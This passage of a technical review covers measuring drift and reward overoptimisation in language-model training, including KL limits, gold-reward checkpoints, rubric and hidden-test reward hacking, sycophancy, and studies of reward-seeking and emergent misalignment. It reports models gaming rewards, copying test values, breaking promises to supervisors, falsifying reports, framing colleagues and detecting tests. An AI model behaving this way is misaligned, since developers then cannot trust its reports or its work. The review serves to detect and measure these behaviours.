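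The divergence can be unbounded even when most of the model's writing is still readable. Because the human distribution comes first in the divergence, the total goes to infinity if the model's probability for even one human response goes to zero.

A third theorem states that loosening any limit on language drift raises the maximum reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't constrain drift without giving up some performance. But to reach the maximum, the model must give the most likely answer with certainty, and ruling out every other answer is enough to make the divergence infinite. This would be true of a model that always answered "4" to 2 + 2, even if it wrote in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that on problems people usually get wrong, correct answers after human-like reasoning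 would mean that the reasoning had changed its meaning. They do not establish how much a practical limit would reduce reward, and their experiments don't test this theorem.

Those experiments compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They used three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and five random seeds per method, for a total of 30 runs. To estimate drift, the researchers cut off each chain of thought at ten points and had three other small models predict the answer it was leading to, without seeing the question. Reasoning is less legible if these predictions match the original model's answer less often. The table compares the best checkpoints from each method. A negative difference means that reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.

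| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised training | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The differences barely changed when the researchers matched checkpoints by accuracy. They attribute the exception to Qwen's head start. Scored on its first answers, Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, and it mostly needed to learn to stop writing after answering. Llama and Gemma began at 8% and 3% by the same measure, so they had to learn something new, and the odd language seems to have developed in the process.

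That explanation is plausible, but there are only three models, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting accuracy. The measure also compares two trained models, so part of the gap could exist because supervised training on written-out solutions made the reasoning clearer, rather than because reinforcement learning made it less clear. Sullivan and Koller note that the drift was much milder than the illegible text reported from some frontier models.

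When the readers were copies of the same model trained with other seeds, Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was again less legible after reinforcement learning, by 0.17 and 0.09 respectively. Separate runs had apparently drifted in different directions. A developer therefore can't assume that drift found in one run will recur in the next, or that a model's reasoning will be legible to another model with the same training. Since the reward here depended only on the answer, it makes sense to measure KL separately for the reasoning and the answer.

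### Rare habits and large totals

The habit that rose from 0.1% to 5% of responses added 0.148 nats, although it became 50 times as common. Suppose that over the same run the model went from opening 10% of its responses with "Certainly" to opening 90% that way. That harmless change would add 1.76 nats, about twelve times as much.

Ordinary changes of wording can hide the habit. If they contribute 5 nats per response, the logged divergence would be about 5.15 nats with the habit and 5 without it. If the log-probability differences are normally distributed, a divergence of 5 nats implies a standard deviation of about 3.2 nats between responses. The average of 500 responses then has a standard error of 0.14 nats, about the same size as the habit's contribution. More samples would reduce this error, but nobody knows what the total would have been without the habit.

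A behaviour that rises from 0.1% to 100% of responses adds only ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, to the divergence from the starting model if nothing else changes. In the reasoning models whose divergences reached hundreds of nats, a habit could therefore appear in every answer and account for only a few per cent of the distance.

A small total is more informative than a large one because it limits how much every behaviour can have changed, including behaviours nobody has thought of. If KL(new‖start) is 0.15 nats on a set of prompts, a behaviour that appeared in 0.1% of the starting model's responses to those prompts can now appear in at most about 5%, and one that appeared in half of them can now appear in at most about 77%. The limit is loose for rare behaviours, since even a total of 0.01 nats would allow one to grow eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%.

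The distance also does not show whether a change was harmful or beneficial. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning and found that stronger penalties generally reduced changes from the starting model in measured traits such as sycophancy, whether those changes were harmful or beneficial.

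## Experiments with a held-out gold-standard reward

A developer can score a model's answers with a gold reward to find out whether the model improves or worsens as it moves away from the starting model. Several research groups have tracked a proxy reward and a gold reward over the same run to see whether and when the two diverge.

### The first controlled experiment

Human labels are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The researchers used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept 10% of these comparisons for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,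 on the rest.

They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so no weights change. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, which Gao and his co-authors called overoptimisation.

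Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. When the model in training had 6 billion parameters rather than 1.2 billion, it gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between its proxy and gold scores.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with an average of zero. Among answers with proxy score s, the average gold score is then

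s × Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) ).

If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises by half as much as the proxy score. It lags behind the proxy but never falls. The gold score can fall only if the proxy becomes less accurate as the model moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. A widening gap between the two scores is therefore weaker evidence of damage than a falling gold score.

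### Where the gold score peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas in d fitted the gold score R well:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly it later declines. Gold scores are scaled so that the starting model scores zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

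Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β·exp(α/β − 1).

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

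This example uses a reinforcement learning run with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.4. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. The example assumes that d rises by 0.25 per checkpoint. They found no good formula for the proxy score, but it eventually rose roughly linearly with d, so the example sets it equal to d.

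| Checkpoint | d | KL from starting model (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 18 | 4.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 6 | 36 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 8 | 64 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 10.0 | 0.8 |

The gold score peaks near checkpoint 18 and loses more than half its gain by checkpoint 40. Throughout the decline, the proxy gives the newer of any two checkpoints a higher score.

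Even with the gold reward, detecting a decline depends on which checkpoints are compared. Checkpoint 40 still scores 0.8 above the starting model, so comparing those two would show a clear improvement. The gold score never drops by more than 0.08 between neighbouring checkpoints, and detecting a drop of that size takes about 2,500 responses from each. Detecting the drop from checkpoint 18, the best so far, to checkpoint 40 takes about 16 responses from each. The first-model rule had the same weakness in the simulations of medical software.

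The location of the peak is also hard to predict. The peak in this example is at 20 nats, but it would be at about 35 nats if β were 10% lower and about 13 nats if β were 10% higher. A developer who set a KL limit from a curve fitted early in the run could easily miss the peak by a factor of two.

### KL penalties and fresh labels

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score. The penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much as early stopping would. They tested this with only one model size and one proxy size, and warned that the result could be sensitive to training settings.

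Collecting new labels and retraining the proxy during the run should do more, because the new proxy learns from the model's current answers. If a run covers distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each, their formula predicts a final gold score of d(α − β ln d + β ln k). In the example, four stages would raise the score at d = 10 from 0.8 to 6.3. This is hard to believe, and it assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add up across stages. When *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated retraining with a gold reward model, overoptimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and overoptimisation never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, though it left less room to optimise.

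The amount of preference data also limits how far training can usefully go. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the basic design with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain in gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller.

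In the simplified theory, the right KL budget grows with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 nats. The fit was very good, but the optimisation used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of the model's answers, which are simpler than a long training run.

### Direct preference methods

DPO and similar methods overoptimise even though they have no separate reward model, and so no proxy score to watch. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. The gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

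Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. With loose constraints, the models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then declined. The smallest model declined soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, did about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than for either formula.

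Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the many answers that appear in none of the preference pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contains two comparisons between the first and second, with each preferred once. A model that splits its probability evenly between those two minimises the DPO loss, but so does a model that always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. Within each model size, training loss and accuracy at predicting preferences were poor guides to the win rate, so monitoring them would not have shown when to stop training.

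### Rubric rewards

Many developers now use rubrics to train models on open-ended tasks. A rubric lists criteria for a prompt, such as mentioning a drug's side effects, and a judge model checks whether the answer meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This proxy is easier to inspect than a single score from a reward model, but models still exploit it.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model on a separate medical benchmark. The gold score, from the stronger judge, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak of 67.5%.

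Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in a judge would shift its whole curve up or down, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. A gold judge whose errors change along with the model could still produce this pattern. They consider that unlikely because the wrongly credited criteria and increasingly uniform answers suggest the model had learned templates.

As a remedy, they left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut earned reward every time. This hardly changed the peak gold score but reduced the decline that followed. In the 8-billion-parameter science run, the score fell by 16.4 points with about half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points when all were used.

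A more accurate training judge can reduce reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. A panel of three frontier models from different companies supplied the gold scores. Every 25 steps, the study measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

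HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, showed the same contrast. The score peaked at step 200 under the weak judge and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but it was still improving at the end under the strong judge. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact step numbers may not be reliable.

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described remains a useful warning, because it has recurred with newer models, different training algorithms and a different kind of proxy. However, the rubric studies plot scores against training steps, so they don't test the formulas in d. The strong-judge runs also show no comparable fall on the gold scores used.

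### Coding rewards and hidden tests

In coding, the proxy is often a set of tests and the gold standard is a larger or harder set. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. In a database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test might need both in one query.

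Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only a fifth of the variation. Further rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. The agents revised programs while their weights stayed fixed, so the experiment resembles best-of-n sampling more than training.

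*SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it can come from honest programs with bugs that the visible tests miss. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts a solution as cheating only when a monitor finds signs such as values copied from the visible tests. The proxy overstates quality in either case, but the cause is very important when judging whether training is strengthening a habit.

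The evidence from training itself is mixed. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), accuracy on two reasoning tasks rose sharply on training problems but stagnated or fluctuated on held-out problems. But a careful experiment on code found no measurable harm from a flawed reward.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks. One set of runs received reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. The two versions were otherwise the same, and each had five random seeds. The original tests inflated the measured reward by 8.4 points, and inspection showed that nearly half of the programs counted as wrongly rewarded were in fact incorrect. Yet after 400 steps, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on held-out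 tasks, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during the 400 steps or in a continuation to twice that length.

This is probably because each task's tests accept different mistakes, which the untrained model already made. Learning a wrong program for one task does not help with the next. In contrast, a tidy summary that satisfies "well organised" earns reward on every prompt with that criterion, so training can turn it into a general behaviour. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs, but the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that any error in the proxy leads to growing drift. The model must also be able to exploit the error repeatedly.

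### What can serve as gold

**Fresh human labels** are closest to what developers want, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and people can reward outputs that only look good. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look like it was grasping a ball. Their experiment excludes this problem because it defines the gold model's preferences as correct. Human feedback is also a poor check on training that used the same kind of feedback, as in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o.

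**Hidden tests** are easy to run and their results are hard to dispute, but tests hidden from the agent may still determine its reward. In the repository-level training that *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes, hidden tests supply the reward, so they are the proxy, and a developer would need another set, outside the reward, to serve as the gold standard. The paper also studies agents that recover the official fix from the software environment, which developers usually build by copying a project's repository and resetting it to an earlier state. A copied fix would pass any correct test, however well hidden, because the tests check the program and not how the agent obtained it.

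**A stronger reward model or judge** can score thousands of answers overnight. The one that Yang and colleagues used costs at least 20 times as much per token as their training judge, which makes it affordable to run every 20 steps but not on every training answer. The stronger model's errors may overlap with the proxy's, particularly if the two learned from similar data. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges giving high marks to empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content was missing. A stronger judge may make this mistake less often without avoiding it entirely.

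Testing the judge on ordinary answers may not reveal such errors. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the result of training depends on the proxy's accuracy among the best answers rather than its average accuracy. The same concern applies to a gold judge, because late in a run it will mostly score highly optimised answers unlike any in its validation set.

**An ensemble** averages the scores of several judges or requires the judges to agree. If each of k judges makes errors with variance s², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). With ρ = 0.5, averaging three judges reduces the variance by a third, and adding more judges can never reduce it by more than half. Mahmoud and colleagues chose models from different companies, which probably lowers ρ, but they could not rule out errors that the panel shared with the training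 judge.

A gold standard can also share the proxy's definition of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical model from the strong-judge run with its starting model. Panel members preferred the final model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The final model was more complete but less concise, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to avoiding errors and other faults.

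Scores on HealthBench, which also uses rubrics, had kept rising throughout that run. The judges without a rubric could be wrong, but judge models tend to favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones is hard to dismiss. A developer who wants an independent check needs one that measures something different and uses a different grader.

Any of these standards becomes less useful once developers use it to choose checkpoints. If 40 checkpoints were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.045, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 0.1 on average. Developers who repeat this selection over many runs and settings are optimising against the gold reward, which makes it a second training target. Best-of-n sampling shows that selection alone can cause overoptimisation. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping another gold set and using it only once,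 to score the chosen checkpoint.

### A stopping rule and its limits

The simplest rule is to score checkpoints with the gold reward at regular intervals, stop training after two consecutive declines and return to the best checkpoint. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule in a simulated computing cluster. It caught 99% of the overoptimising runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on training loss caught 38% and wrongly stopped 25%.

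The researchers designed the simulated curves to peak and then decline, so the results show that the rule works if real curves have that shape. Even on these curves, the rule almost never acted when it waited for four declines, and scoring only every 30% of the run saved less than 1% of the computing time.

In the worked example, the first two declines after checkpoint 18 are 0.003 and 0.008, far too small to measure, so the two-decline rule would respond mostly to noise there. When the underlying score is flat, any three successive noisy scores have a one-in-six chance of falling twice in a row.

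A safer version stops when the gold score is more than two standard errors below the best so far. With 500 responses per checkpoint, that is a drop of about 0.13, which the example reaches around checkpoint 25. The developer wastes the compute for seven checkpoints but loses nothing else if the earlier checkpoints are still on disk.

Some tests on real models support stopping early. On Llama 2 7B, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training, and GPT-4 rated the resulting model above one trained with a KL penalty. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They gave the model the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas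 the training reward under the weak judge never indicated a stopping point.

All these rules depend on a measure of overall quality, which is poorly suited to detecting a particular habit. Suppose the gold judge deducts 0.1 from any answer that mentions a goblin. As the habit in the running example grows from 0.1% to 60% of responses, the average gold score falls by only 0.06. An improvement of 0.1 elsewhere would more than offset this, and the run would continue under the rule.

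## Behaviour rates measured along training runs

An average quality score can dilute a habit enough to hide it. Counting how often the habit occurs at successive checkpoints avoids this. Researchers have tracked sycophancy this way for several years. More recently, they have tracked cheating on coding tasks and how much a model's behaviour depends on its estimate of its grader's preferences.

### Sycophancy from pretraining to the final model

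In 2022, Perez and colleagues compared models after different amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their sycophancy test used questions about politics, philosophy and language research, and measured how often a model agreed with the user's stated views.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) took a 52-billion-parameter model from that earlier work and measured three kinds of sycophancy during reinforcement learning. The model increasingly adjusted its feedback and its answers to suit the user, but mimicry, or repeating a user's mistake, showed no clear trend. A developer who tracked only mimicry would have missed the increases in the other two.

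Much of a model's sycophancy may be present before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three families of open models (SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3) on questions from Perez and colleagues, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Sycophancy rose from the base model to the final model in every family, but in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 most of the rise came before preference training. DPO then raised Tülu 3's sycophancy by 7.2 percentage points, mainly on philosophy questions, where it had barely changed during supervised fine-tuning.

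A second test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objected. Preference training lowered this rate for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but raised it for OLMo 3 by 3.3 points, from about 60%. A rate that stays flat through a reinforcement run can therefore have been high before the run began, so models from earlier stages are worth measuring too.

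*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) applies the same test to 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, including 504 from pretraining. Each trial contains a first-person account of a moral problem, a verdict the researchers wrote for the assistant, and a reply from the user. The reply opens with an opinion, a bare challenge or a neutral filler line. Some models change their verdicts easily whatever the user writes, so without the filler line, a checkpoint that had merely become less consistent would look more sycophantic.

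### How the grader gap works

A behaviour can stay the same while the reason for it changes. A model may keep a promise because its developers want honesty or because it expects a grader to reward honesty. These reasons lead to different behaviour only when what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research created that disagreement artificially in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards, and they measured it at four checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

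For each comparison, the researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used the style. If f is the style, then

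grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and users prefer the alternative − rate of f when the grader prefers the alternative and users prefer f.

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points. A model that weighted both parties equally would score about zero, and one that gave the users more weight would score below zero. The documents described only what the parties wanted and never showed a model acting on those wishes, so imitation can't explain a gap.

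The documents have to give the parties conflicting preferences. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models inferred what the others wanted. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of an invented EU rule on coding style, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model could do what the grader likes in order to please its users, unless it also believes that the users want the opposite.

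Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the preferences in the prompt, which takes far less compute than training two copies, but the gaps did not grow between the first checkpoint and the last, and many of them shrank. Models sometimes recognised the stated conflict as a test and reasoned about what the evaluator wanted. The last checkpoint was also less responsive to instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps whatever its motives. Both are good reasons to distrust the prompt version. The researchers also count the absence of the expected rise against it, but this is a weaker reason because they had set out to test whether the rise occurred.

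### The o3 run

The main measurements used three neutral features of Python style, such as single or double quotation marks, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. To cover three features, six pairs of parties and two directions, the researchers trained 36 copies per checkpoint, or 144 for the run. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks and calculated each gap on each set from about 1,800 responses. They reported the gaps in log-odds because a style that already appears in 95% of programs has little room to become more common.

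Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three parties trended upward. Gaps among those three parties changed comparatively little. The paper plots the gaps without listing their sizes, but it lists the estimated probability that each gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Pair | All 14 sets | Short Python tasks | Coding with an ethical dilemma |
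|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.171 |
| Grader and leadership | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.886 |
| Grader and EU law | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Users and leadership | 0.623 | 0.129 | 0.079 |
| Users and EU law | 0.980 | 0.430 | 0.485 |
| Leadership and EU law | 0.835 | 0.092 | 0.527 |

A high probability means the gap probably grew, but the increase may have been small. The gap between users and EU law probably grew too, though by less than the gaps involving the grader. In the tasks with an ethical dilemma, however, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

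The probabilities account for the limited number of responses but not for differences between training runs, because the researchers trained only one copy per setting. When they trained one setting five times on a smaller model, the style appeared in 82% to 86% of programs. However, those five copies shared more than 80% of their documents and used an earlier version of the method, so the real variation could be larger.

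Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. To finish a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then use it anyway. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each rate based on about 300 responses.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
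| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards results had not made it much less honest. Most of the gap came from the other copy, which broke far fewer promises once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A count of broken promises alone would not have shown how much the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader.

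### Other explanations for the rise

Later checkpoints mentioned the invented preferences more often. On ten of the task sets, among the responses with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1% to 11%. The grader's gaps might therefore have grown simply because later checkpoints made more use of what the documents taught them. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, and the probability that the gaps had grown was still at least 0.997.

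That check is weaker than it looks because it discarded about 99% or more of the early checkpoint's responses on each of those ten sets. The models also almost never mentioned any party except the grader, so the remaining responses were mostly ones in which the model was already thinking about the grader. Readily recalling the grader's wishes may itself be part of reward-seeking, in which case no filter can fully separate the two.

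Other checks were more convincing, as the rise remained when the researchers compared responses with reasoning of similar length, used percentage points instead of log-odds, or included garbled responses. One explanation is only partly ruled out. As a model gets better at programming, graders may come to mind more easily than users because they are more closely associated with code. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not yet done so.

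They also tested the method on models whose tendencies were already known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two open models to exploit the rewards in coding tasks. This training raised the average grader gap for one style feature from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster. The documents never mentioned the exploits that either model had learned.

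The method did less well with a model that the researchers had trained to please users. On three of the four task sets, that model still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b had leaned further that way, so the gap moved in the right direction, and the researchers think the training was too weak. Together, these tests suggest that a change in the gap is more reliable than its absolute size.

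Højmark and colleagues propose using the gap as an early warning of reward hacking during training, though nobody has yet tested it for that purpose. A developer who tested only one pair of parties and one style feature would train two copies per checkpoint instead of 36. That is still much more work than sampling responses to fixed prompts, so the method would suit occasional checks.

### Awareness of being tested

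A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a change in awareness can look like a change in behaviour. On the prompt-based tasks, o3 reasoned more about feedback and oversight at the late checkpoint than at the early one, but the more obvious signs of reward-seeking hardly changed. On tests aimed at such behaviour, o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in 39% to 42% at both checkpoints. Someone who tracked only those two rates would have missed the increase in reasoning about feedback and oversight.

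A model can also be aware of a grader without writing about it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers for OpenAI's alignment blog, cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Anthropic reports that unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training in a later model, Claude Fable 5.

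Developers can track signs that a model knows it is being tested, using the same prompts they use to measure other behaviours. If deception falls from 10% to 5% while these signs rise from 2% to 20%, the fall is weak evidence of greater honesty. Reporting deception separately for responses with and without these signs would help, but the model would still have noticed the test in some of the responses without them.

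### Does cheating on code spread to other behaviour?

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began misbehaving in unrelated situations, a pattern known as emergent misalignment. Outsiders could not check this directly because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with four open models, two from the Olmo family and two from GPT-OSS.

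The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning on coding problems and recorded the rate of cheating throughout. In some runs, the prompt described possible exploits and included an instruction not to use them. In others, the model had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits. The researchers also gave the models six tests of misbehaviour outside the training tasks.

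Most of the prompted runs learned to cheat. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. Misbehaviour on the six tests was much less consistent. The next table covers the document runs that learned to cheat. The published overall scores match a plain average over the six tests, so the last column can be calculated.

| Model and random seed | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five |
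|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

Most of the differences in the overall score come from one test, which measured whether the model would frame a colleague. Without that test, seed 2 looks worse than seed 1 for both models. Reporting only that misalignment rose to 12.8% would describe the model poorly, because it failed one test most of the time and the others rarely.

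AISI also trained control models in the same way but with the exploits disabled. The Olmo 7B control also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so Golechha and colleagues could not clearly attribute the high scores of the 7B model trained with exploits enabled to cheating. For Olmo 32B, the rise over the control was significant. Comparing only with the starting model would have attributed changes to cheating that ordinary training also produced.

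Only one run had misalignment results for every checkpoint. For the others, the researchers chose a checkpoint just after cheating peaked, which can show that cheating and misalignment occur together but not which came first or whether misbehaviour kept growing. A single late checkpoint can also miss temporary behaviour, as in one Olmo 32B run where the model learned to cheat and then stopped.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on varied coding tasks with flawed rewards and left the models to discover the flaws. Both learned to cheat. On one task held out of training, a model cheated steadily more as training went on. But scores on the same six misalignment tests stayed near zero, apart from a failure that Kimi had sometimes shown before training. An automated audit of GPT-OSS also found no significant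 differences.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because the strongest misalignment in AISI's experiments came from Olmo models, which Yudelson and Ivanov did not train. GPT-OSS-120B is the only model in both studies, and both found that its cheating caused little wider harm. In AISI's runs, it did not learn to cheat from documents alone, and it became only slightly more misaligned when it learned to cheat from prompts. With documents and prompts together, its misalignment score fell.

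The choice of model is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Yudelson and Ivanov showed that a kind of supervised fine-tuning known to cause broad misalignment also causes it in both of their models. They suspect that AISI's synthetic documents made a difference by teaching "reward hacking" as a single trait with sinister associations, whereas their own models learned a collection of separate tricks.

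AISI's results give this idea some support. Training on the documents raised misalignment scores for Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning, although Anthropic had seen no rise. Among the most misaligned runs, Olmo 7B scored about 4% with prompts alone, and 10% and 15% with both prompts and documents. But Olmo 32B scored about 6% either way. The runs with documents also started from differently prepared models.

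The difference might come from Yudelson and Ivanov's more varied tasks, or their training might have been too weak. A KL penalty probably doesn't explain it, since neither they nor the AISI runs in the table above used one. Yudelson and Ivanov tried few seeds and settings, and had to discard the end of the GPT-OSS run because the model had begun to produce random tokens. A direct test would train the same model on the same tasks with and without the documents, over several seeds.

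### What one run can show

The o3 study covers one run of one model. It shows that reward-seeking, as the researchers measured it, can increase during reinforcement learning, but not how often this happens or how large the increase usually is. More responses or checkpoints from the same run would not answer these questions, because they all share whatever was peculiar to that run.

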